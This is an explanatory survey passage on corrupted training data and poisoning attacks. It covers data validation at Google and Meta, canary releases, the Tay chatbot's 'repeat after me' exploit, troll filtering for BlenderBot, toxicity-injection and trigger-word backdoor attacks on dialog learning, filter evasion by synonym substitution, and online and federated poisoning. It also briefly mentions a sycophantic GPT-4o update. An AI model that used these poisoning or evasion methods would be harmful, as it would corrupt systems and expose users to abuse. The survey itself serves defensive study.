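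Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing the average prediction with the average outcome. On the first day of the bug, this check would show a clear gap within the slice, where the average prediction is 2% but 6% of visits end in a purchase. If the slice is 5% of traffic, the gap over all traffic is only 0.2 percentage points. When the model retrains that night, it can learn that "guests" in the slice buy on 6% of visits, provided it also receives an input that identifies the slice, such as device type. If it does learn this, the check passes the next day, even within the slice, but the model can no longer distinguish shoppers who buy on 2% of visits from those who buy on 10%.

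Comparing the new model with the old one doesn't reveal the bug either. Many pipelines release a retrained model if it does better than the current one. Here it does, and it is the better model to serve while the bug lasts, because 6% is a better guess for the slice than 2%. But releasing it removes the symptom that might have led someone to the bug.

In *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues report that when training data at Meta is corrupted, the data held back for testing the retrained model is likely to be corrupted too. They also report that models are retrained every few hours or days, and that engineers often need longer than that to find and fix a bug.

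Shankar and colleagues also point out that fixing a bug can cause a second drop in accuracy. In their example, sound stops working in the newest release of the Facebook app. Features such as whether the sound is muted become wrong for everyone who has updated, and the model that ranks the news feed does worse. Retraining fits the model to users who appear to have muted everything, so its accuracy drops again when the sound comes back.

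### Checking data before a model trains on it

Google responded to faults like the −1 bug by testing the data separately from the model. Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues (2020) justify this in *TensorFlow Data Validation* by arguing that data errors can harm a model whatever algorithm it uses. Their system combines several kinds of check.

The software starts from a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. For each feature, the schema gives the type, whether every record must contain it, and which values are allowed. Writing this by hand for thousands of features would be tedious, so the software infers a first draft from existing data and engineers correct it. *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* describes a similar approach at Amazon, a tool that profiles a large dataset and automatically suggests constraints.

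The simplest check compares one batch of data, such as a day's log, with the schema. It finds missing columns, negative ages and text where there should be a number. It would have missed the −1 bug, because the schema had to allow −1. A separate code for "the lookup failed" would have made the faulty records easy to tell from genuine ones. Sculley and colleagues had already listed the use of plain integers for rich information among the warning signs of a badly designed system.

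Another check compares each batch with an earlier one. If −1 was rare yesterday and common today, the code has probably changed. By the second full day of the bug, however, both batches contain the fault and look alike, so the check no longer detects it. When an engineer fixes the code, the share of −1 drops, and the system may raise an alert about the corrected data. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference period avoids these problems, but ordinary product growth will eventually set off alerts.

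The system also compares training data with serving data, which is what the model receives while it answers requests. A difference between the two is called training-serving skew. It often arises because two programs compute the same feature, one in a nightly job and one live, and somebody changes only one of them. Sculley and colleagues also mention features that don't exist in production, which engineers have to replace with substitutes when the model goes live. Engineers can look for skew by comparing each feature of the same request in both datasets, or by comparing the overall distributions.

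In the −1 outage, comparing the training and serving values for each request would not have revealed the bug, because the system logged the faulty live values directly and the two copies matched. Logging live values is a common way to prevent skew between training and serving. It ensures that the model trains on what it will later receive, but it also carries any bug in the live values into the training data.

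The last kind of check tests the training code by running it on made-up records that the schema permits. If the schema allows zero and negative numbers but the code takes a logarithm, which is undefined for them, the test fails immediately and the engineer learns that the schema and the code rest on different assumptions. At Google, both the schema and the code accepted −1, so this test would have passed too. The comparison between days therefore has the best chance of catching the bug, but its success depends on how large a change must be to trigger an alert.

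### How large a change should raise an alert

A chi-squared test is the textbook way to check whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. With enough data, it nearly always finds that they do. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is "yes" in 50.0% of records on Monday and 50.1% on Tuesday. With 10,000 records a day, the test statistic is 0.02, far below the conventional threshold of 3.84. With 10 million records a day, it is 20, which is highly significant, even though such a small difference is very unlikely to matter to any model. Large companies have enough data for nearly every feature to fail such a test every day.

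Zinkevich and colleagues instead measured the largest change in the share of any single value, which mathematicians call the L-infinity distance:

d(p, q) = max |p(v) − q(v)|, taken over all values v.

Here p(v) is the share of records with value v in one batch and q(v) is its share in the other. In the yes-or-no example the distance is 0.001, however many records there are. An engineer can also choose a threshold without knowing any statistics, because a distance of 0.1 means that some value's share has risen or fallen by ten percentage points.

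The measure's weakness is that it can't exceed the share of records that changed. Suppose the bug turns the shop's purchase counts into −1 for 5% of traffic, and the alert threshold is 0.1. These are the shares before and after.

| Previous purchases | Before the bug | After, all traffic | After, faulty slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (guest) | 2% | 6.9% | 100% |
| 0 | 48% | 45.6% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 | 35% | 33.3% | 0% |
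| More than 5 | 15% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Largest change | | 0.049 | 0.98 |

The feature is useless in the faulty slice, but the distance over all traffic is 0.049, about half the alert threshold. A bug confined to 5% of traffic can't push the distance above 0.05, however badly it damages those records.

A team could lower the threshold or run the comparison separately for each slice, but both produce more false alarms. With 20,000 features and 200 slices, there are four million comparisons a day, and if one in 100,000 raises a false alarm, somebody has to investigate 40 of them every day. Adding comparisons for a few important features and large slices takes little work and is probably worthwhile, but adding them for every feature and slice is not.

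Zinkevich and colleagues, who built the system, report that hundreds of product teams at Google used it to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day. They credit it with catching errors early, improving models through better data and saving engineers time on debugging. The system came as part of Google's standard training platform, so the number of users is weak evidence of how many faults it missed. Teams at Meta had schema checks in place, according to Shankar and colleagues, but still had many problems with corrupted data.

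### Why engineers switched their alerts off

Shankar and colleagues interviewed engineers at Meta before building a new system. An earlier tool had alerted the engineer on duty whenever the share of records containing a feature fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took a lot of effort, and they eventually abandoned the method.

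Many of those alerts were probably correct that a feature had broken. With tens of thousands of features, some are almost always broken, and most of the time it makes no difference, because the model hardly uses them or gets the same information from others. Shankar and colleagues therefore counted a day's data as corrupted only if a model retrained on it then did noticeably worse, for example if its accuracy fell 5% below the average of the past week. Under this definition, the engineer has to decide whether the data is bad enough to stop the next retraining. Stopping it too often leaves the model in service out of date.

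Their method, GATE, reduces each day's data to a summary. For every feature, it computes six statistics, including the average, the share of records that contain a value, and the distance from the previous day's distribution. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average over the past seven days, then groups features that tend to move together and averages within each group. It compares the day's summary with the most similar earlier days on which nothing went wrong, and raises an alert if the summary is very different from those too. A quiet Sunday that differs from Saturday therefore doesn't raise an alert if earlier Sundays looked much the same.

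The grouping reduces false alarms because engineers often create many versions of one feature, such as watching a video for one, two or five seconds. If each version has its own alarm, one unusual day sets off all of them.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines that predict whether a user will click on a recommendation. The baseline was an earlier method that also compared daily summaries but treated every feature alike. They set each method to catch 90% of the bad days and measured precision, the share of alerts that were real. GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second, an average of 2.1 times. On average precision, a separate measure that summarizes performance over all possible alert settings, GATE scored 2.3 times the baseline on the first pipeline but 0.9 times on the second.

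Suppose, to illustrate a 2.1-fold gain with invented numbers, that data goes bad on 10 days out of 70 and the old method's precision is 30%. To catch nine of the bad days, it raises 30 alerts, 21 of them false. A method with 63% precision would raise about 14 alerts, five of them false. Engineers on duty might well ignore the first system and pay attention to the second, which is why Shankar and colleagues cared more about precision than about the other measure.

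The test was small, however. On the first pipeline, between 17% and 33% of days were bad, depending on how severe a drop had to be to count, so the result is based on roughly five to ten bad days. On the second, about half the days were bad, and methods that look for unusual data do poorly when faults are that common.

GATE might also miss a bug like the one at Google, because it averages over groups of features. It measures changes in standard deviations, which makes a small but unusual shift in one feature easier to detect. If the share of −1 normally varies by 0.2 percentage points, a jump from 2% to 6.9% is more than 24 standard deviations, although it falls below a fixed threshold of 0.1. But in a group of 50 features where the other 49 behave normally, that jump adds only about half a standard deviation to the group's average. Shankar and colleagues themselves write that an engineering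 bug typically breaks a single feature.

GATE works best when one fault breaks many related features. In one case at Meta, a model with more than 10,000 features had performed badly for several days for no known reason. Most of the features had at least one unusual statistic, so a plain list of anomalies didn't help engineers find the cause. The most unusual group that GATE found consisted largely of audio features, which led the engineers to an audio bug.

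### What shadow tests and canary releases catch

Engineers can also look for faults before a change reaches everyone. SE-ML's *Enable Shadow Deployment*, an online guide to engineering practice, recommends a shadow test for every production system because live data may differ from the data used for training and testing. A shadow test can reveal crashes, slow responses and odd predictions on real inputs.

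Whether shadow testing would catch a bug like the one at Google depends on which part of the system is shadowed. Machine Learning at Scale (2025), a practitioner's blog, describes a setup in which a single step computes the features for both the old and the new model. If the bug is in that step, both models receive −1, and comparing their outputs may not reveal it. Running the old and new versions of the feature code side by side would work better. If the bug affected 5% of traffic, the two versions would disagree on about one request in twenty, which engineers could notice without a statistical test.

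Google recommends canary releases because test environments never match production exactly. Some defects will get past testing, and a canary release limits how much traffic they affect. Google has automated much of the evaluation. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day, including changes to datasets. Canary releases are good at exposing faults that make the service fail or slow down, and unlike shadow tests, they can show how users react.

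Subtle damage to a small share of traffic is much harder to detect. If the −1 bug reduces purchases by a tenth in 5% of the canary's traffic, the canary's purchase rate falls from 6% to 5.97%. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take at least 2.5 million visits in the canary alone, or 250 million visits to the whole site if the canary receives 1% of traffic. Most canaries will end long before that, and the faulty code will go out to everyone. Checking the canary's data instead of its sales would work far better, because the share of −1 values more than triples and a few thousand records are enough to show it.

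Neither shadow deployment nor canary release keeps bad records out of the training data. Even a shadow version can contaminate the data if it writes its computed features to the shared log. A canary usually adds few bad records, since 1% of traffic for one day is about 0.03% of a 30-day window, but the number grows quickly if the canary passes and the faulty code reaches more traffic.

To protect the training data, the team has to hold back the trial's records until it has judged the change. The pipeline that Shankar and colleagues describe already does part of this, because each model retrains only on records of the requests it served. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, the conference version of their 2023 paper, shows a typical arrangement in which the main model receives 95% of traffic, one experimental model 2% and the others 3%. All their records go into one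 table, each labelled with the model that served the request.

The label identifies only the model, so it doesn't help when the fault is in feature code that all the models share, which can happen when a feature is refactored. The record would also need the version of that code. Some ranking systems use interleaving, which Machine Learning at Scale lists as a stage between a canary and full release. Interleaving mixes results from two models in one response, so a label on the whole response doesn't identify which model supplied the clicked result.

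Holding records back also delays what the model can learn from them. Kloft and Laskov suggested 24 hours for their intrusion detector, but a shop that judges a change by completed purchases or returned goods may have to wait weeks. If its model predicts fast-changing tastes, the shop can't hold back all the data for that long. It can hold back the 1% of traffic in a canary, provided that someone set up the labels before the trial began.

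## 2016–2023: Chatbots that learned from the public

Labelling a trial's records helps when the company's own software is at fault. A chatbot that learns from conversation can also get bad records from its users, who write part of its training data. Microsoft and Meta both released such chatbots to the public, and Microsoft withdrew one, Tay, in less than a day.

### What happened to Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps. Tay imitated the slang of a teenage American girl, and Microsoft described it as research into "conversational understanding". According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and on material by professional comedians. They planned for it to learn more language patterns from its conversations and use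 them in later ones.

A few hours after the launch, a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board, encouraged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users found that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Within 16 hours Tay had posted more than 95,000 tweets, some praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized on 25 March and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", as the BBC's *Tay* reports. Lee wrote that his team had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot, but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack. He did not say what the oversight was. The filtering included fixed, safe answers on certain sensitive subjects, but a list of subjects gives little protection against a command that lets the user dictate the reply.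 Volunteers in a user study also have little reason to behave like a crowd trying to embarrass Microsoft. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and removed it again after it posted about smoking drugs.

### Whether Tay learned from the trolls

Microsoft's claim that Tay got smarter through conversation may have referred to personalized replies, which a chatbot can produce by storing facts about each user without changing its parameters. Tay's website, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, connected getting smarter with a more personalized experience. Tay is nevertheless often described as a model that trolls retrained. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning", and Microsoft's publicity encouraged that reading. Walker (2016) quotes one of Tay's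 developers, who told BuzzFeed on launch day that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it.

A report carried by Zeus News, based on a search through Tay's tweets, found that many of the nastiest copied users on request. Such copying required no learning. A Microsoft spokesperson told the trade magazine eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. This comment concerns how Tay replied, and it is unclear from it whether Tay's training played any part.

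Tay also wrote offensive posts when users hadn't given the command. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. IEEE Spectrum argues that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language. In its one example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". But Tay's original training data included public text, and a program that combines phrases from such text could have produced that sentence without learning from users. Tay might also have stored users' messages and reused them as replies, which would have contaminated its operational data but not its parameters.

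The repair depends on the explanation, because disabling a command or deleting stored messages does not undo a change to the parameters. Microsoft could have checked for such a change by asking the launch version and that evening's version the same questions. Lee's apology contains no such comparison, and *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) says that the incident left "limited technical information", although it also counts the incident as an attack on training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), like NIST, counts only attacks on training as poisoning, including attacks on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). By that definition, the "repeat after me" posts were not poisoning, and there is too little public evidence to classify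 the rest.

Tay is better evidence about how users behave, since a single post brought a hostile crowd within hours. Yet Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident, so good behaviour in one place was a poor predictor of behaviour in another.

### Separating helpers from trolls

In 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to keep improving through conversation, to the public in the United States. Meta wanted the conversations as training data, but paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages in a sample to be off topic, nonsensical, rude or otherwise bad. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages in the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. Paying people to check every message would remove much of the saving from using public conversations.

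In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tested whether software could separate helpful users from trolls. They began with simulated users, because nobody knows for certain which of real users' labels are wrong. They took 200 messages from a set that paid workers had written for an earlier safety project, 10% of them unsafe, and gave each simulated user about ten. Each user labelled their own messages "safe" or "unsafe", and a small language model learned to classify messages from those labels. Helpers labelled every message correctly, while the standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

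The final test used 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The score averaged the model's accuracy on safe messages with its accuracy on unsafe ones, so a model that called everything safe would have a 50% error rate rather than the 10% that a simple count of errors would give. The error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

To find bad labels, Ju and colleagues divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part using a model trained on the others. A label that differs from the prediction is suspicious, but one mismatch is weak evidence because a model trained on so few messages, many of them mislabelled, makes plenty of mistakes. Seven mismatches in ten messages from the same user are much stronger evidence, because the model is less likely to be wrong so often about one honest person.

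One of their methods combines both kinds of evidence in a trust score:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels).

Trust in a label is the probability the model gives it, and α sets how much the message counts compared with the user's record. Suppose two users send the same ambiguous message and mark it "safe", and the model gives that label a probability of 0.4. The first user's other labels have an average trust of 0.9, and the second user's average 0.3. With α at 0.5, the first user's label scores 0.65 and the second's scores 0.35, so a cutoff of 0.5 keeps only the first.

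The table gives error rates for this method and three simpler ones. Dropping messages removes every label that differs from the model's prediction. Dropping users removes every user whose labels differ from the model's predictions too often. The combined method drops the worst users and then the suspicious messages of those who remain. In every row but the first, half the users are trolls of the kind described.

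| Trolls' behaviour | No filter | Drop messages | Drop users | Drop both | Trust score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Give wrong labels 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Same, with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
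| Label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Send only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Perfectly removing the standard trolls' data would have cut the error rate by 23 points, from 31% to 8%. The combined method cut it by 19 points, and dropping messages alone cut it by 12. The table shows that a user's record was useful as a supplement to judging each message. Ju and colleagues conclude more broadly that methods which take account of the user work best, but dropping users alone never beat dropping messages alone, because it also discards the correct labels that a part-time troll provides. Using the record also led to many false alarms. Against standard trolls, the combined method caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of what it discarded should have stayed. A service with millions of conversations can probably tolerate that loss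 more easily than a small one.

The last row covers what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages without obvious swearwords or threats and mark them all safe. Against these trolls, all four filters made the model worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that the model can't learn to recognize such messages when nobody in the training data labels any of them correctly. That is only part of an explanation, because dropping users removed 63% of these trolls' examples with no false alarms and still ended with the highest error rate of all.

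The real conversations from BlenderBot 3 resemble this difficult case, because users did not label their own messages and the training process would have accepted them all. Three paid workers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. The researchers then tried to find the bad messages with an existing safety classifier. Adding the average score of the user's other messages worked better than scoring each message alone. The researchers did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the filtered conversations, so the test does not measure how much a later chatbot would have improved.

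All these methods need users with a history. A crowd like the one that found Tay could send one message from each of many new accounts, leaving almost no record to average. The methods also need correct labels to outnumber false ones. When half of all labels were wrong, the unfiltered model did no better than guessing, and a model that inaccurate can't be used to identify untrustworthy users.

### How toxic users change the next version

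Ju and colleagues trained a model to recognize unsafe messages. Weeks and colleagues studied how a chatbot changes when it trains on its own conversations, a method called dialog-based learning. The training program treats each human message as an example of a good reply to the few turns before it. It does not use the chatbot's own replies as examples, so that the model does not learn to repeat its mistakes. An insult from a user therefore becomes an example of what the chatbot should say.

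The researchers tested two small chatbots. They built one, DD-BART, from a public language model and a collection of everyday dialogues. The other was an early BlenderBot, which Meta had trained on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, since experiments on people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The researchers generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each chatbot. In a share of these that they chose, an automated attacker made all its turns toxic, meaning insulting, threatening or otherwise harmful. Its messages came from abusive tweets, a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, or a general language model prompted to be rude.

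After one round of retraining, Weeks and colleagues counted how often each chatbot gave a toxic reply to friendly and to toxic messages. The table shows the most effective of the three attacks in each case.

| Poisoned conversations | DD-BART, friendly messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, friendly messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
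| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |

With 1% of conversations poisoned, a company testing the new version with polite questions would see at most about two toxic replies in a thousand, while DD-BART would give a toxic reply to about one in seven toxic messages. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that counted toxic replies missed about a third of the toxic text in its own tests. Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted better because of the conversations Meta had chosen, but the two chatbots also differed in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

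The attacker could also plant a backdoor by sending a harmless message containing a chosen word, waiting for the chatbot's answer, and then replying with abuse, so that the log repeatedly showed abuse following that word. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of friendly messages containing the word and 1.3% of those without it. The same attack made BlenderBot give toxic replies to 6.5% of friendly messages containing the word. That rose to about 71% when the attacker's insults were more alike, although repetitive insults are easier for a company to find and delete.

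### How well filters worked

An obvious defence is to delete toxic messages before training. Against the 30% attack using the Reddit-trained chatbot, the researchers' own filter reduced DD-BART's toxic replies to toxic messages from 60.5% to 5.9%, and BlenderBot's from 40.1% to 2.2%. The test favoured this filter because it was trained on toxic language similar to the attacker's. Perspective, a widely used public filter, detected only 17% of the toxic messages at its recommended setting. With Perspective at a stricter setting, both chatbots still gave toxic replies to about 11% of toxic messages.

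Filters worked much less well when the attacker tried to evade them. Without access to the company's own filter, the attacker replaced words with synonyms until a publicly available toxicity classifier no longer flagged the text. With the researchers' filter in place, DD-BART then gave toxic replies to 36.7% of toxic messages. A second filter on the chatbot's outgoing replies reduced this to 18.2%, compared with 5.4% when the attacker did not try to evade detection.

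Toxic training data can get past a filter without synonyms. *Optimus* (2025), a later study of toxicity learned during fine-tuning, also tests training examples in which the chatbot agrees with a toxic message. A reply such as "you're so right" is harmless by itself, so a filter can detect the problem only if it also checks the preceding message.

Weeks and colleagues evaluated only individual conversations and left the detection of malicious accounts to others. A user's record might expose someone whose messages each narrowly pass the filter, but neither they nor Ju and colleagues tested this against an attacker who rewords messages. The attacker could respond by using more accounts. Poisoning 1% of this training data took 240 conversations, and an automated attacker could conduct each from a different account.

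Checks on users are also based on the assumption that bad data comes from badly behaved people. Attackers can misuse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without typing anything offensive, and sincere approval can also skew training, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

The 2023 experiments covered only one round of retraining. In a live service, conversations with the retrained chatbot would train its successor, and some users would answer its insults with more insults. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate from one version to the next or whether the model would correct itself.

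## 2018–2022: How much harm a poisoned data stream can do

The chatbot studies trained each new model once, on a finished set of conversations, but some production systems never stop training. In online learning, the training program updates the model's parameters after each example or small batch before taking the next. Cursor's Composer works similarly but updates less often. The order of the data matters because each example changes the model that will process the next one, and later examples gradually overwrite the effects of earlier ones.

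A running average, the same rule that moved the centre of Kloft and Laskov's fixed-weight detector, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the whole model is one number, w, and the program updates it after each example x:

w ← w + 0.01(x − w).

The newest example has a weight of 0.01, and each earlier example has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it. The last 50 examples together make up 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5% of the total weight, however long the history. In a single batch of 100,000 equally weighted examples, the same 50 would make up 0.05%. If every genuine value is 0 and an attacker supplies the last 50 examples of the day, each with a value of 10, w finishes at 3.95 under the online rule and at 0.005 in the batch. The online model also recovers quickly, since 500 more genuine examples bring w back down to about 0.03.

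The 0.01 is the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. Many programs reduce it as training goes on, and this changes which examples count most. The table applies four learning rates to a stream of 400 examples, where t is the number of examples so far.

| Learning rate | Weight of the first 40 examples | Weight of the last 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.9% | 33% |
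| 0.1/√t | 4.4% | 19% |
| 1/t (an ordinary mean) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.25/t | 38% | 2.6% |

An attacker who can change only 40 examples should therefore choose the end of the stream in some systems and the beginning in others.

### Choosing where in the stream to attack

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) measured what an attacker gains from knowing the order of the data, and distinguished two settings. In the semi-online setting, a company trains on a stream but uses only the final model, so the attacker cares only about that model. In the fully online setting, the model is in use while it learns, as with a tool that predicts stock prices, and the attacker wants errors throughout.

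Let f(w) be the error rate of a model with parameters w. An attacker who can change K of the T examples in the stream tries to maximise

f(w_T) in the semi-online setting, or f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_T) in the fully online setting.

Each model in the sequence must be the one the training program would produce from the previous model and the next example. The altered examples must also stay within a permitted range, because otherwise one enormous value could wreck the model.

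This is harder than poisoning a fixed dataset because a change to example 100 alters the model that processes example 101, which alters the next model, and so on through the stream. Wang and Chaudhuri trace the effect with the chain rule from calculus, multiplying together each model's influence on the next. The attacker also has to decide which examples to change, and there are more than 10^19 ways to choose ten out of 400.

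They tried three shortcuts. The incremental attack repeatedly alters whichever example currently has the most influence. The interval attack searches for the best run of consecutive examples to alter. The teach-and-reinforce attack spends part of its budget at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly over the remainder.

The tests used linear classifiers, streams of 400 examples and four datasets, including spam and handwritten digits. Two other attacks were included for comparison. One used an established method for fixed datasets and put its examples in random positions, and the other reversed labels. Both did less damage than the best attack that took account of the examples' order. Even the order-aware attacks weren't very effective on the simplest dataset, which consisted of artificial points.

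In the semi-online setting, the incremental and interval attacks changed examples near the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly (as 1/√t), and near the beginning when it fell fast (as 1/t), as expected from the running average. In the fully online setting, they mostly changed examples near the beginning, where a change affects more of the models that follow, though on some datasets the incremental attack spread its changes out. Wang and Chaudhuri found the semi-online setting easier to attack, probably because the final model can depend heavily on a few examples. They suggested replacing the final model with the average of all the models from the second half of the stream, but did not test this.

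Timing also affects how much harm an accident does. If a company trains at a constant learning rate and freezes the model every midnight, a logging fault at 11 p.m. will do more harm than the same fault in the morning. A real attacker would have less control over timing than the one Wang and Chaudhuri assumed, who knew the entire stream in advance.

### Which filters held

The usual precaution is to discard examples that look abnormal before the model trains on them. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when such filters can stop an attacker from steering a linear classifier to a chosen target.

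| Defence | What it does | When an attack succeeds quickly | When no attack can reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm filter | Rejects examples whose features are too large overall | Always | Never |
| Centroid filter | Rejects examples too far from the average of their class | The limit is loose enough to admit an example whose features are all zero | The limit is tight and the genuine classes push the model away from the target |
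| Slab filter | Measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages | The limit is loose enough to admit an all-zero example | The limit is tight and the target reverses the model along that line |
| Trusted labelling | Lets the attacker write the example but has someone else label it | Correctly labelled examples of any small size can push the model towards the target | No mix of correctly labelled examples pushes that way |

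Each example pushes a linear model in the direction of its features, or the opposite direction if it belongs to the other class. An attacker therefore needs permitted examples that push the current model towards the target. A filter that admits the all-zero example also admits small examples in every direction around it, and the attacker can send many of them. With a tight Slab limit, every permitted example pushes the model the same way along the line between the classes, so the attacker cannot push it the other way, however many examples they send.

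Wang and colleagues then attacked classifiers for tumours, film reviews, digits and clothing, trying to reverse each one with 80 to 200 added examples. The results broadly followed the theory, and the norm filter was the weakest. The Slab filter could resist the attacks while admitting 70% to 80% of genuine examples. The researchers did not test trusted labelling because they had no suitable source of labels.

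Rejecting a fifth of genuine data is a large loss, and the rejected examples may well come from unusual customers, on whom the model already has the least data. The centroid and Slab filters also need class averages calculated from clean data that the attacker cannot alter. Averages from last year's traffic will eventually go out of date, and the company will then need another clean sample.

In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and did not know what was coming next. The Slab filter again did best. Error was usually lowest when the filter admitted 70% or 90% of genuine examples, because a stricter filter slowed learning and a looser one let in too much poison.

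The amount of harm also depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. Wang and colleagues prove this with two artificial cases that both use the norm filter and one poisoned example for every ten genuine ones. When the input is a single number whose sign gives the answer, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of genuine examples. When there are 10,000 features and each genuine example contains only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million genuine examples, because each of these corrects only one of the 10,000 parameters while a poisoned example can shift them all. The running average recovered quickly because it had only one parameter, which every genuine example corrected. The film-review classifier was more like the second case, and with weak filters it made more extra mistakes than there were poisoned examples.

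### Preparing a model for one bad update

A company can also monitor a model's accuracy and stop training when it falls. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to evade this safeguard by keeping accuracy roughly normal until a single update ruins it.

Training on a batch moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. This normally reduces the error on other data too, because the batches resemble each other. For a small update with learning rate β, the change in error on other data is approximately

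−β × (g_other · g_batch),

where each g is a gradient, the list of numbers showing how the error responds to each parameter. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the error falls. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the error rises.

The attacker picks a later batch as the trigger and tries to make the product for that batch as negative as possible by altering a long series of earlier batches. Each altered batch has to train the model much as the genuine one would have, to maintain accuracy, while moving the parameters slightly closer to the point where the gradients conflict. The trigger can be an ordinary, unaltered batch, whereas a backdoor's trigger appears in an input to the finished model.

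Pang and colleagues first trained an image classifier on clean data from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 82.09% after 1,000 preparatory updates. One more update, on a clean trigger batch, reduced it to 27.66%. Without preparation, a poisoned batch reduced accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy was 22.5% after 200 preparatory steps and one further update.

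These results come from a simulation in which the attacker altered the parameter updates directly. When it could change only the pixels of the training images, and only within a small limit, the largest drop in accuracy in one step was about 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, or about six when it altered a tenth of each batch. The attacker also needed to know the model's current parameters throughout. If it alters all the data during the preparation, the poisoned data makes up less than 5% of the model's total training data, but the attacker has had complete control for 1,000 updates in a row.

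Clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, helped when the limit was strict. At the same attack strength, accuracy after the trigger was 27.66% with a limit of 10, 69.5% with a limit of 1, and 81% with a limit of 0.1. Strict clipping also made the model learn more slowly.

A company that tests each version before release would notice the collapse in time to keep it from users. But rolling back to the previous version would not fully repair the model, because that version is the one the attacker prepared. It works normally but would collapse again if it trained on the same trigger. The company would have to go back to a version from before the attacker began preparing the model, and it might not be able to tell from the accuracy record when that was.

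### The case that realistic attackers are too few

Federated learning gives outsiders some of the access that Pang and colleagues' strongest attack requires. Many devices, called clients, train a shared model. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a sample of clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns only the change in the parameters, and the server averages these changes. The company running the server never sees the data, so it can't check for poisoning. An attacker can poison the data on a device, or break into the device and return a made-up change. Researchers call the second attack model poisoning.

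By 2021 researchers had published many papers on such attacks and on elaborate defences against them. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that most of this work had little to do with real systems. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard.

Shejwalkar and colleagues objected mainly that earlier work on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy had typically assumed the attacker controlled an unrealistically large share of clients, 20% to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. They considered at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning, which would be a million Gboard phones. For model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device, they considered at most 0.01% realistic, or 100,000 phones.

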